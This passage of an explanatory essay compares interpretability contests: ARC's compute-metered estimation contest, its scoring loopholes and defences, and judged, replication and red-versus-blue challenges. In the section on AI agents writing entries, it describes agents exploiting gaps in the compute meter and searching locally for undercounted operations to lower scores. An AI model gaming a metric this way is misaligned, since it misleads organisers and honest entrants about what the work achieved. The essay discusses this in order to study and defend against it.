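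It was unclear whether this broke the rules. The forum thread *Rules clarification* points out that one part of the rules allowed bundled code and set how it would be counted, while another made attempts to evade the accounting grounds for disqualification. Someone who ran fast code outside the meter hadn't tampered with any count. With the deadline close, another entrant said that stopping work on such code would mean falling behind if the organisers accepted it, but continuing would be wasted effort if they didn't.

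At the end of July, AIcrowd limited participants' code to one core. A participant replied that this had changed the top scores by a factor of about six, but that unmetered arithmetic still counted about half as much as metered arithmetic. Some entries still had only 2 million to 13 million metered operations in a total count of more than 230 billion, so nearly all of that total came from time outside the meter.

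AIcrowd declined to set an automatic limit on that share. It explained in *Will the private re-evaluation verify instrumented share?* that some unmetered time is legitimate and that raising λ for everyone would mostly penalise honest entrants. ARC would instead examine the code of entries in line for a prize. A participant had also calculated the lowest, and so best, score that plain sampling could reach. AIcrowd replied in *A bet on a floor, filed before the reveal* that a score below this isn't in itself evidence of miscounting, because the contest exists to find methods that beat plain sampling.

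Counting time towards the score also made scores depend on the hardware. *Recommendation*, a participant's analysis written with help from an AI system, reports that identical code got quite different scores depending on how busy the grading machines were. It proposes capping the unmetered time, penalising it more heavily, or banning unmetered computation and scoring only what the meter counted. The ban would remove both the dependence on hardware and the lighter penalty for unmetered computation.

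### Two scores that disappeared

For much of Phase 1, two entries led the public leaderboard with scores of 0.00095 and 0.015 (in units of 10⁻⁷, where lower is better), compared with 6.5 for plain sampling and 0.91 for the best documented method. The squared errors behind the two scores were a few billionths. A plain sampler would need more than ten million inputs to match that, but the budget allowed only about 65,000.

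Participants studied these entries and reached different conclusions. In *Where the closure family's floor actually is*, amalgonim found that the leaders' errors were still 18 to 48 times larger than the random noise in the organisers' answers, so such scores weren't impossible in principle. In a longer analysis, amalgonim ruled out most known types of method and calculated that memorising the public networks couldn't account for the results. qi_zhang5 audited the meter and concluded that the leaders weren't using metering tricks. trim_qewas analysed one leader's public results and suggested that the method might be a new one based on the directions of the inputs.

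AIcrowd then rescored the public leaderboard to close Phase 1, and both entries disappeared from it. One of the entrants behind them reappeared mid-table with a score of 1.34. Almost every other score stayed the same.

jamesrahenry later wrote that participants had already shown the two scores couldn't be genuine and that the organisers "eventually agreed". This claims too much. Several of the best-informed participants had left open the possibility of an unknown method, and jamesrahenry's own survey says the entries were "removed, not explained". The removal is good evidence that the organisers found something wrong. It doesn't tell anyone whether the entries exploited the meter, used a forbidden technique or failed for some other reason, so other organisers can't learn from the case how to prevent the next one.

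### What each defence closes

Scoring entries on the 50 hidden networks as well as the public ones lets the organisers see when an entry does much better on the public set. This scoring also helped marius_binner, because AIcrowd published how much computing each entry used on the hidden networks. But the hidden results don't change the public ranking, so this defence only detects overfitting.

The final ranking uses new networks made from private random seeds, so a program gains nothing by recognising old networks by name, and having drawn easy networks for the leaderboard no longer helps. New networks do not fix errors in the meter, though, because it will still undercount the same operations.

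For those errors, the organisers corrected the price for everyone and reran the affected entries. They said that finding a gap wouldn't by itself lead to disqualification, and offered prizes of $500 to $5,000 for useful contributions, including bug reports. This policy has worked reasonably well. Besides williawa and mliston, one participant reported that some calculations had a negative price and supplied the fix, and others also sent corrections. But an entrant who keeps quiet about a gap can hold an undeserved place until somebody else reports it, and loses only that advantage when the organisers rescore.

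Repeated rescoring also confused honest entrants. The participant konstantin_baltsat saw an entry rank 16th under one version of the grader and a later version of the same method rank 40th, despite a slightly better score. Changes to the grader and new entries from other teams had both moved the rankings, so the fall in rank was weak evidence about the method.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd cut the limit from 50 submissions a day to 10, which makes it slower to extract information about the public networks. Those networks don't decide the prizes, so the main benefit is that entrants can trust the public leaderboard more.

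In a bigger change, the organisers required all computation to go through the meter, much as *Recommendation* had proposed. In Phase 1, code outside the meter could do all of an entry's work. Entrants may now submit only Python code and data files. The rules forbid bundled numerical libraries, compiled code, extra processes and anything else that computes without the meter counting it. The charge is now just F. Each program gets at most 0.4 seconds per network outside the meter, and using that time for substantial calculation still breaks the rules. Even if someone got fast code past the checks, 0.4 seconds on one core would add computation equal to only about 3% of the Phase 2 budget at the speeds estimated above.

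The new rule closes the time loophole but makes the meter's accuracy more important, because the meter is now the only measure of how much an entry computes. Participants reported more problems with how it counted computation during Phase 2. AIcrowd said it would release a corrected version and rescore the affected entries before teams nominated their final ones. Data files are still allowed, including tables calculated in advance, so the organisers reserve the right to decide that a file isn't really data.

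Finally, automated checks examine every entry, AI agents help examine those flagged, and a person reviews any that remain unresolved. This can catch tricks that nobody wrote a rule against. But the process is slow, and an entry can stay on the leaderboard while it is under review. AIcrowd said the number of adversarial entries in Phase 1 had persuaded it to inspect the top entries more thoroughly before awarding prizes. That inspection was still going on when Phase 2 opened.

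### Why new test networks are so easy to make

The organisers can replace the whole test because a program generates both the networks and the answers. A random seed determines each network's weights, and each answer comes from a billion runs of the network, according to AIcrowd's *How Ground Truth Is Generated*. This takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations for a Phase 1 network. At 10 trillion operations per second, hardware would take about seven minutes per network and could compute the answers for 200 networks in a day. AIcrowd also publishes the command that generates networks and their answers, so entrants can test their methods on new ones.

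Few other interpretability contests could do this. To add a planted circuit, organisers have to train a network and check that it follows the circuit, and most attempts may fail, as they did for Tan and colleagues. For an auditing test, someone has to invent each new hidden behaviour and train it into a model. For the olympiad contest, mathematicians had to write templates for altering each problem. MIB's organisers could easily collect new sentences, but entrants submit circuits for particular models and would have to start again if the organisers changed the models.

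ARC's contest avoids this work by asking about a network's behaviour, which anyone can measure without understanding the network. Organisers of other contests could do the same by requiring entrants to submit programs that predict behaviour. They would still need many trained models that differ in interesting ways, and training those takes far more compute than drawing random weights.

### When AI agents write the entries

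The contest encourages entrants to use language models (AIcrowd, *Townhall Summary & Recording*, 2026) but requires them to disclose it. According to jamesrahenry, entrants said in nearly all the late Phase 1 write-ups that AI agents had run most of the experiments while a person directed and checked them. One participant, andrei_bulzan, produced an 82-page report without editing a line of code by hand. Only about 20 of the 311 entrants published their findings, so the overall share of AI-written entries isn't known, but it was probably large.

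An agent told to lower a score can use a better algorithm or an operation that the meter undercounts, and it has no particular reason to prefer the algorithm. People exploit such gaps too, and nobody has measured how many of the exploits in this contest began with an agent. But agents let an entrant try more ideas. The meter is open-source software, so an agent can test thousands of combinations of operations on the entrant's own computer and submit only the one that works. A limit of 10 submissions a day doesn't slow this search.

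Agents also make it harder to judge intent. AIcrowd treats honestly discovering a gap differently from deliberate evasion, which assumes that entrants know what their programs do. An entrant who has never read the code may not know that it exploits an error or recognises the test networks. Pepper's team discovered only afterwards that the largest component of its program did nothing, and a hidden exploit would be just as easy to miss. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), Alignment Research Center asks entrants to label a language model's explanation as guesswork if they haven't checked it, which at least shows reviewers the limits of the entrant's own understanding.

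It therefore makes sense for organisers to rely mainly on defences that work regardless of intent. A program fitted to old networks fails on new ones whether a person or an agent fitted it, and a corrected scoring rule applies to everyone. Penalties for deliberate evasion will deter some people, but they can't deter an entrant who doesn't know that their entry evades the rules.

Agents can also help find the gaps. A language model wrote williawa's explanation of the error in the equation solver and the short program that demonstrated it, and in violeta's case a second model caught the first one's overfitting. Entrants can set up this kind of check themselves by having a separate agent read the code and by testing it on networks the first agent hasn't seen. They have good reason to do so in this contest, because the final ranking will expose overfitting anyway. In a contest with a fixed public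 test and no final re-run, an entrant who removed the overfitting would only drop in the ranking.

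## Prizes judged by people, and checks by replication

Re-running an entry on new networks shows how well it works, but not why it works or whether the idea behind it is new. ARC therefore set aside some of its prize money for its researchers to award after reading about the methods.

### ARC's prize for ideas

The algorithmic contribution prize is worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. The three Phase 2 prizes for the best scores are $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000, so four fifths of the Phase 2 prize money depends on the score alone. Under its guidelines, the Alignment Research Center will award the algorithmic contribution prize to the method it judges to most improve understanding of how to estimate a random network's output from its weights. It prefers mechanistic methods and is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and code that a language model has optimised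 until nobody can follow it. A sampling method can still win if it relies on an interesting observation about the networks' structure.

Entrants must send a PDF that explains the method and name one entry that the grader has already scored, so the judges can compare the explanation with the code. They get an extra week after each phase to finish writing, but can't submit new entries that week. ARC welcomes failed experiments in the write-up. Entrants must also disclose any use of language models in the write-up, and ARC may skip an entry if its write-up makes dubious claims too confidently.

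According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), ARC planned to review about the top ten entries, possibly more, and to look for analysis of the weights that had measurably improved the score. This saves the judges time and ensures that the winning method works, but it could exclude the kind of idea the prize is for. For example, Team Puffi entered a second method in Phase 1 that used no sampling. It scored 16.5 (in units of 10⁻⁷, where lower is better), about two and a half times worse than plain sampling. Yet jamesrahenry reports that on 30 test networks its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's method with the third cumulant, and 48% lower than that of the version with the fourth, for about 1/200 of the computing. A judge who reviewed only the top ten would have missed this progress on the problem ARC cares most about.

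ARC can't easily let a program decide, because it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its researchers and visitors spent about a person-year on the conjecture that might have provided a substitute for one. Since the counterexample to that conjecture, Hilton and colleagues have become less hopeful of finding any simple formal test.

### Do score prizes reward secrecy?

jamesrahenry's survey of Phase 1 methods concludes that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". The first half is plausible. A team near the top gains nothing by helping its rivals, and ednacob, who led Phase 1 after the rescore, had published nothing about the method. Some entrants who did publish held things back. jamesrahenry left one sampling method out of a write-up while the contest was running.

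The numbers are less conclusive. One participant counted 864 entries, most of them undocumented, but these came from far fewer than 864 teams because a team could enter many times. Fourteen more write-ups and related posts appeared between 14 and 18 August, when rivals could no longer use them in Phase 1, but the write-up deadline also fell that week.

The second half of the claim is only partly right. Entrants can send their write-up to the organisers privately, so the contribution prize rewards explaining a method to ARC, not to competitors. The incentive to publish comes more from AIcrowd's smaller community prizes, for which it also considers public write-ups. Teams can keep their methods secret unless they win a prize, in which case they must release their code under an open-source licence or lose the money to the next team.

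Publishing did help other entrants. The participant pranay212 took Team SOX's published method for sorting neurons into those always off, those always on and those that need sampling, and combined it with well-spread input directions. The result had a squared error of 1.55, compared with Team SOX's 2.18, the lowest published figure until then.

ARC might have got more of this by making the leading Phase 1 teams publish before Phase 2 opened. But Phase 2 had twice the prize money, so those teams might then have kept their best methods out of Phase 1.

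### Prizes without a leaderboard

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already run a contest with no score. In early 2022 it asked for algorithms for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The full prizes averaged about $7,800, and 28% of the proposals won a prize or an honourable mention.

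This format suits a problem that nobody knows how to test yet. Entrants didn't need a working program, and ARC could reward several partial ideas instead of picking one winner. But there is nothing to re-run, so a flaw the judges overlook in a proposal may stay hidden until somebody tries to build the algorithm.

Martian, an interpretability research company, has announced a $1 million prize for work on four weaknesses in the field. Findings often don't hold beyond the examples researchers studied, engineers rarely rely on the tools, explanations cover only part of a model, and the methods take too much effort to use on the largest models. Martian wants better benchmarks, mathematical definitions of a correct explanation, methods that transfer between models, and tools that regulators and company boards could use. It also insists that new methods compete with simple alternatives such as prompting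 and fine-tuning, not only with each other.

The prize focuses on models that write computer code, partly because code makes some claims easier to check. Suppose a researcher claims that certain activations hold the value of a variable while a model works through a program. The researcher can run the program to get the variable's true value at every step and compare it with the value read from the activations. As with any probe, a match doesn't show that the model uses those activations.

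Martian plans to award grants and prizes according to how much progress each paper could make on the four problems. Judges therefore have to predict a paper's influence, which is harder than measuring what a method has already done. The announcement names no winners, so there are no decisions to assess yet.

### Replication as a contest

The BlackboxNLP workshop ran the 2025 contest based on MIB. The next year, it instead invited researchers to choose a published interpretability result and test how well it holds up (BlackboxNLP, 2026). One reason was evidence that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

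Take a paper that reports a circuit in GPT-2. An entrant in the Reproducibility Challenge could do any of four things:

- strengthen the baselines, for example by checking whether a random circuit of the same size does as well;
- remove parts of the search method to find out which ones matter;
- repeat the search on another model, task or language;
- score the circuit in another way, such as by testing whether it helps people do something useful.

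BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) asks challenge entrants for reports of up to six pages. Researchers review these without knowing who wrote them, and there is no leaderboard. The call encourages random baselines and asks entrants to report the size of an effect as well as whether it exists. The organisers also welcome negative results, which are usually hard to publish. Reports were due at the end of July and the workshop took place in late October, but the challenge's website gives no findings.

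Even when the reports are out, the share of failed replications won't measure how much of the field is unreliable, because entrants choose which papers to test and may pick those they already doubt. Still, earlier retests suggest that the work is worthwhile. Miller and colleagues retested GPT-2's best-known circuit and found how much its faithfulness depends on the ablation method. Chanin similarly retested SAEBench and found faults in its scores.

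Replication contests have a longer history in language research. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the fifth in a series that began in 2021. Careful review can make these contests slow. In the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which inspired BlackboxNLP's challenge, a paper must pass review at a journal and then a lighter check by the challenge's committee (NeurIPS, 2026).

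AI agents can make replication much faster, but people still have to check the results. Plushcap (2026) summarises a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test 2,226 papers from ICML, a large machine learning conference. They fully reproduced 266 papers (12%), and an automated judge found at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the supposed refutations were wrong. Many other cases were left undecided because code and data were missing or the tests were too small.

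### Two teams and one measure

The 2026 Representational Alignment Challenge, run by the Re-Align workshop, combined a leaderboard with written reports. The blue side tried to show that different networks represent the same inputs in similar ways, and the red side tried to show that they don't. The workshop received seven submissions, with 81 scored attempts on the blue side and 90 on the red. It accepted five reports after a light review, and the two winning teams earned workshop talks.

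A common measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, a researcher makes a table of how alike its activations are for every pair of inputs, after subtracting the average activations. CKA then compares the two tables, K and L:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the bottom adjusts for the size of the tables. The result is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

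Suppose two networks each represent a picture with two numbers. The first number is 3 for dogs and −3 for trucks in both networks. The second is 1 or −1, but it encodes size in one network and colour in the other. For an evenly balanced set of dogs and trucks, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. For the dogs alone it is 0, because the first number, the only one the networks have in common, is the same for every dog.

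The winning red entry exploited this weakness. Differences between classes of input account for most of what CKA measures, so the entry used inputs with a narrower range of meaning, which made the networks look much less alike. The leaderboard shows only a strong score for the red team, but the report explains that the score came from the choice of inputs. That explanation is useful to anyone who treats a high CKA as evidence that two networks work alike.

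The winning blue entry treated the task as picking the group of models with the highest total similarity between pairs. The best group consisted of small convolutional networks, an older design for images, rather than vision transformers. Re-Align suggests that a model's capacity may affect how similar its representations are to those of others. The small networks may also have had more similar designs, and a leaderboard position can't show whether that explains the result.

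### What judges and replications miss

A judge can give an appealing idea too much credit. andrei_bulzan's report on Phase 1 describes a method that runs well-spread inputs through the network and uses formulas to correct the activations along the way. The full method's squared error was 2.09, compared with 5.96 for a simpler set of perpendicular directions. But that improvement combines the effects of better-arranged inputs and all the corrections. In a separate test, the last-layer correction and a small rescaling of the output together reduced the error by only 1.4%. bulzan reported both results, but an entrant seeking the contribution prize would have a reason to report only the first and credit the formulas.

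Judges can guard against this by asking for the score with and without each new idea, on networks the entrant hasn't used before. Without such a test, even an honest write-up can be misleading. Pepper's group had run about 90 experiments on the component that turned out to do nothing.

Judging can also be too slow to guide small changes to a method. Phase 1 write-ups were due in August, but AIcrowd still hadn't decided the Phase 1 contribution prize when Phase 2 opened.

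The criteria can favour the sponsor too. According to AIcrowd's contest page, the contribution prize will go to the entry that most advances ARC's research agenda. That is a fair use of ARC's money, and the larger prizes were open to any method that obeyed the rules. But winning the contribution prize would be weak evidence that ARC's approach is better than others. Martian's focus on code raises a milder version of this concern. Martian asked nine researchers, including Casper and Nanda, to comment on its plans, which gives some protection against a narrow choice of problems but not against biased judging.

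People are still better than automated scoring at catching entries that exploit the scoring system, because a program that enforces the written rules can't flag a trick those rules don't cover. In ARC's contest, participants spotted the entry that treated public and hidden networks differently, and others found and disclosed errors in the compute meter.

Exact replication wouldn't catch such tricks either. Anyone who re-ran mliston's entry on the faulty meter would have got the same excellent score, and Hsia and colleagues' wrapper would inflate scores on the word-deletion tests every time. Replicators find these problems only if they change something, such as the meter, the model or the way of scoring an explanation.

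Replication is better than judging at exposing results that depend on luck or on one team's setup. Team Puffi reported that adding the last of the 129 sets of directions cut the error by 19%, while ely2sh measured an improvement of about 0.9%. A judge who read only one of these reports would have had no reason to doubt it. The two tests weren't identical, but ely2sh's figure is probably more reliable for this question because it comes from 400 networks and 16 rotations of the directions. The rotations matter because ely2sh had found that they could change the error on a single network by a factor of three to five.

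Few entrants had a reason to run such checks on other teams' work. In the last batch of Phase 1 write-ups and related posts, jamesrahenry found only one new case of a team reproducing another team's technique. Organisers could reserve part of the prize money for attempts to replicate the winning methods, whether or not the attempts succeed.
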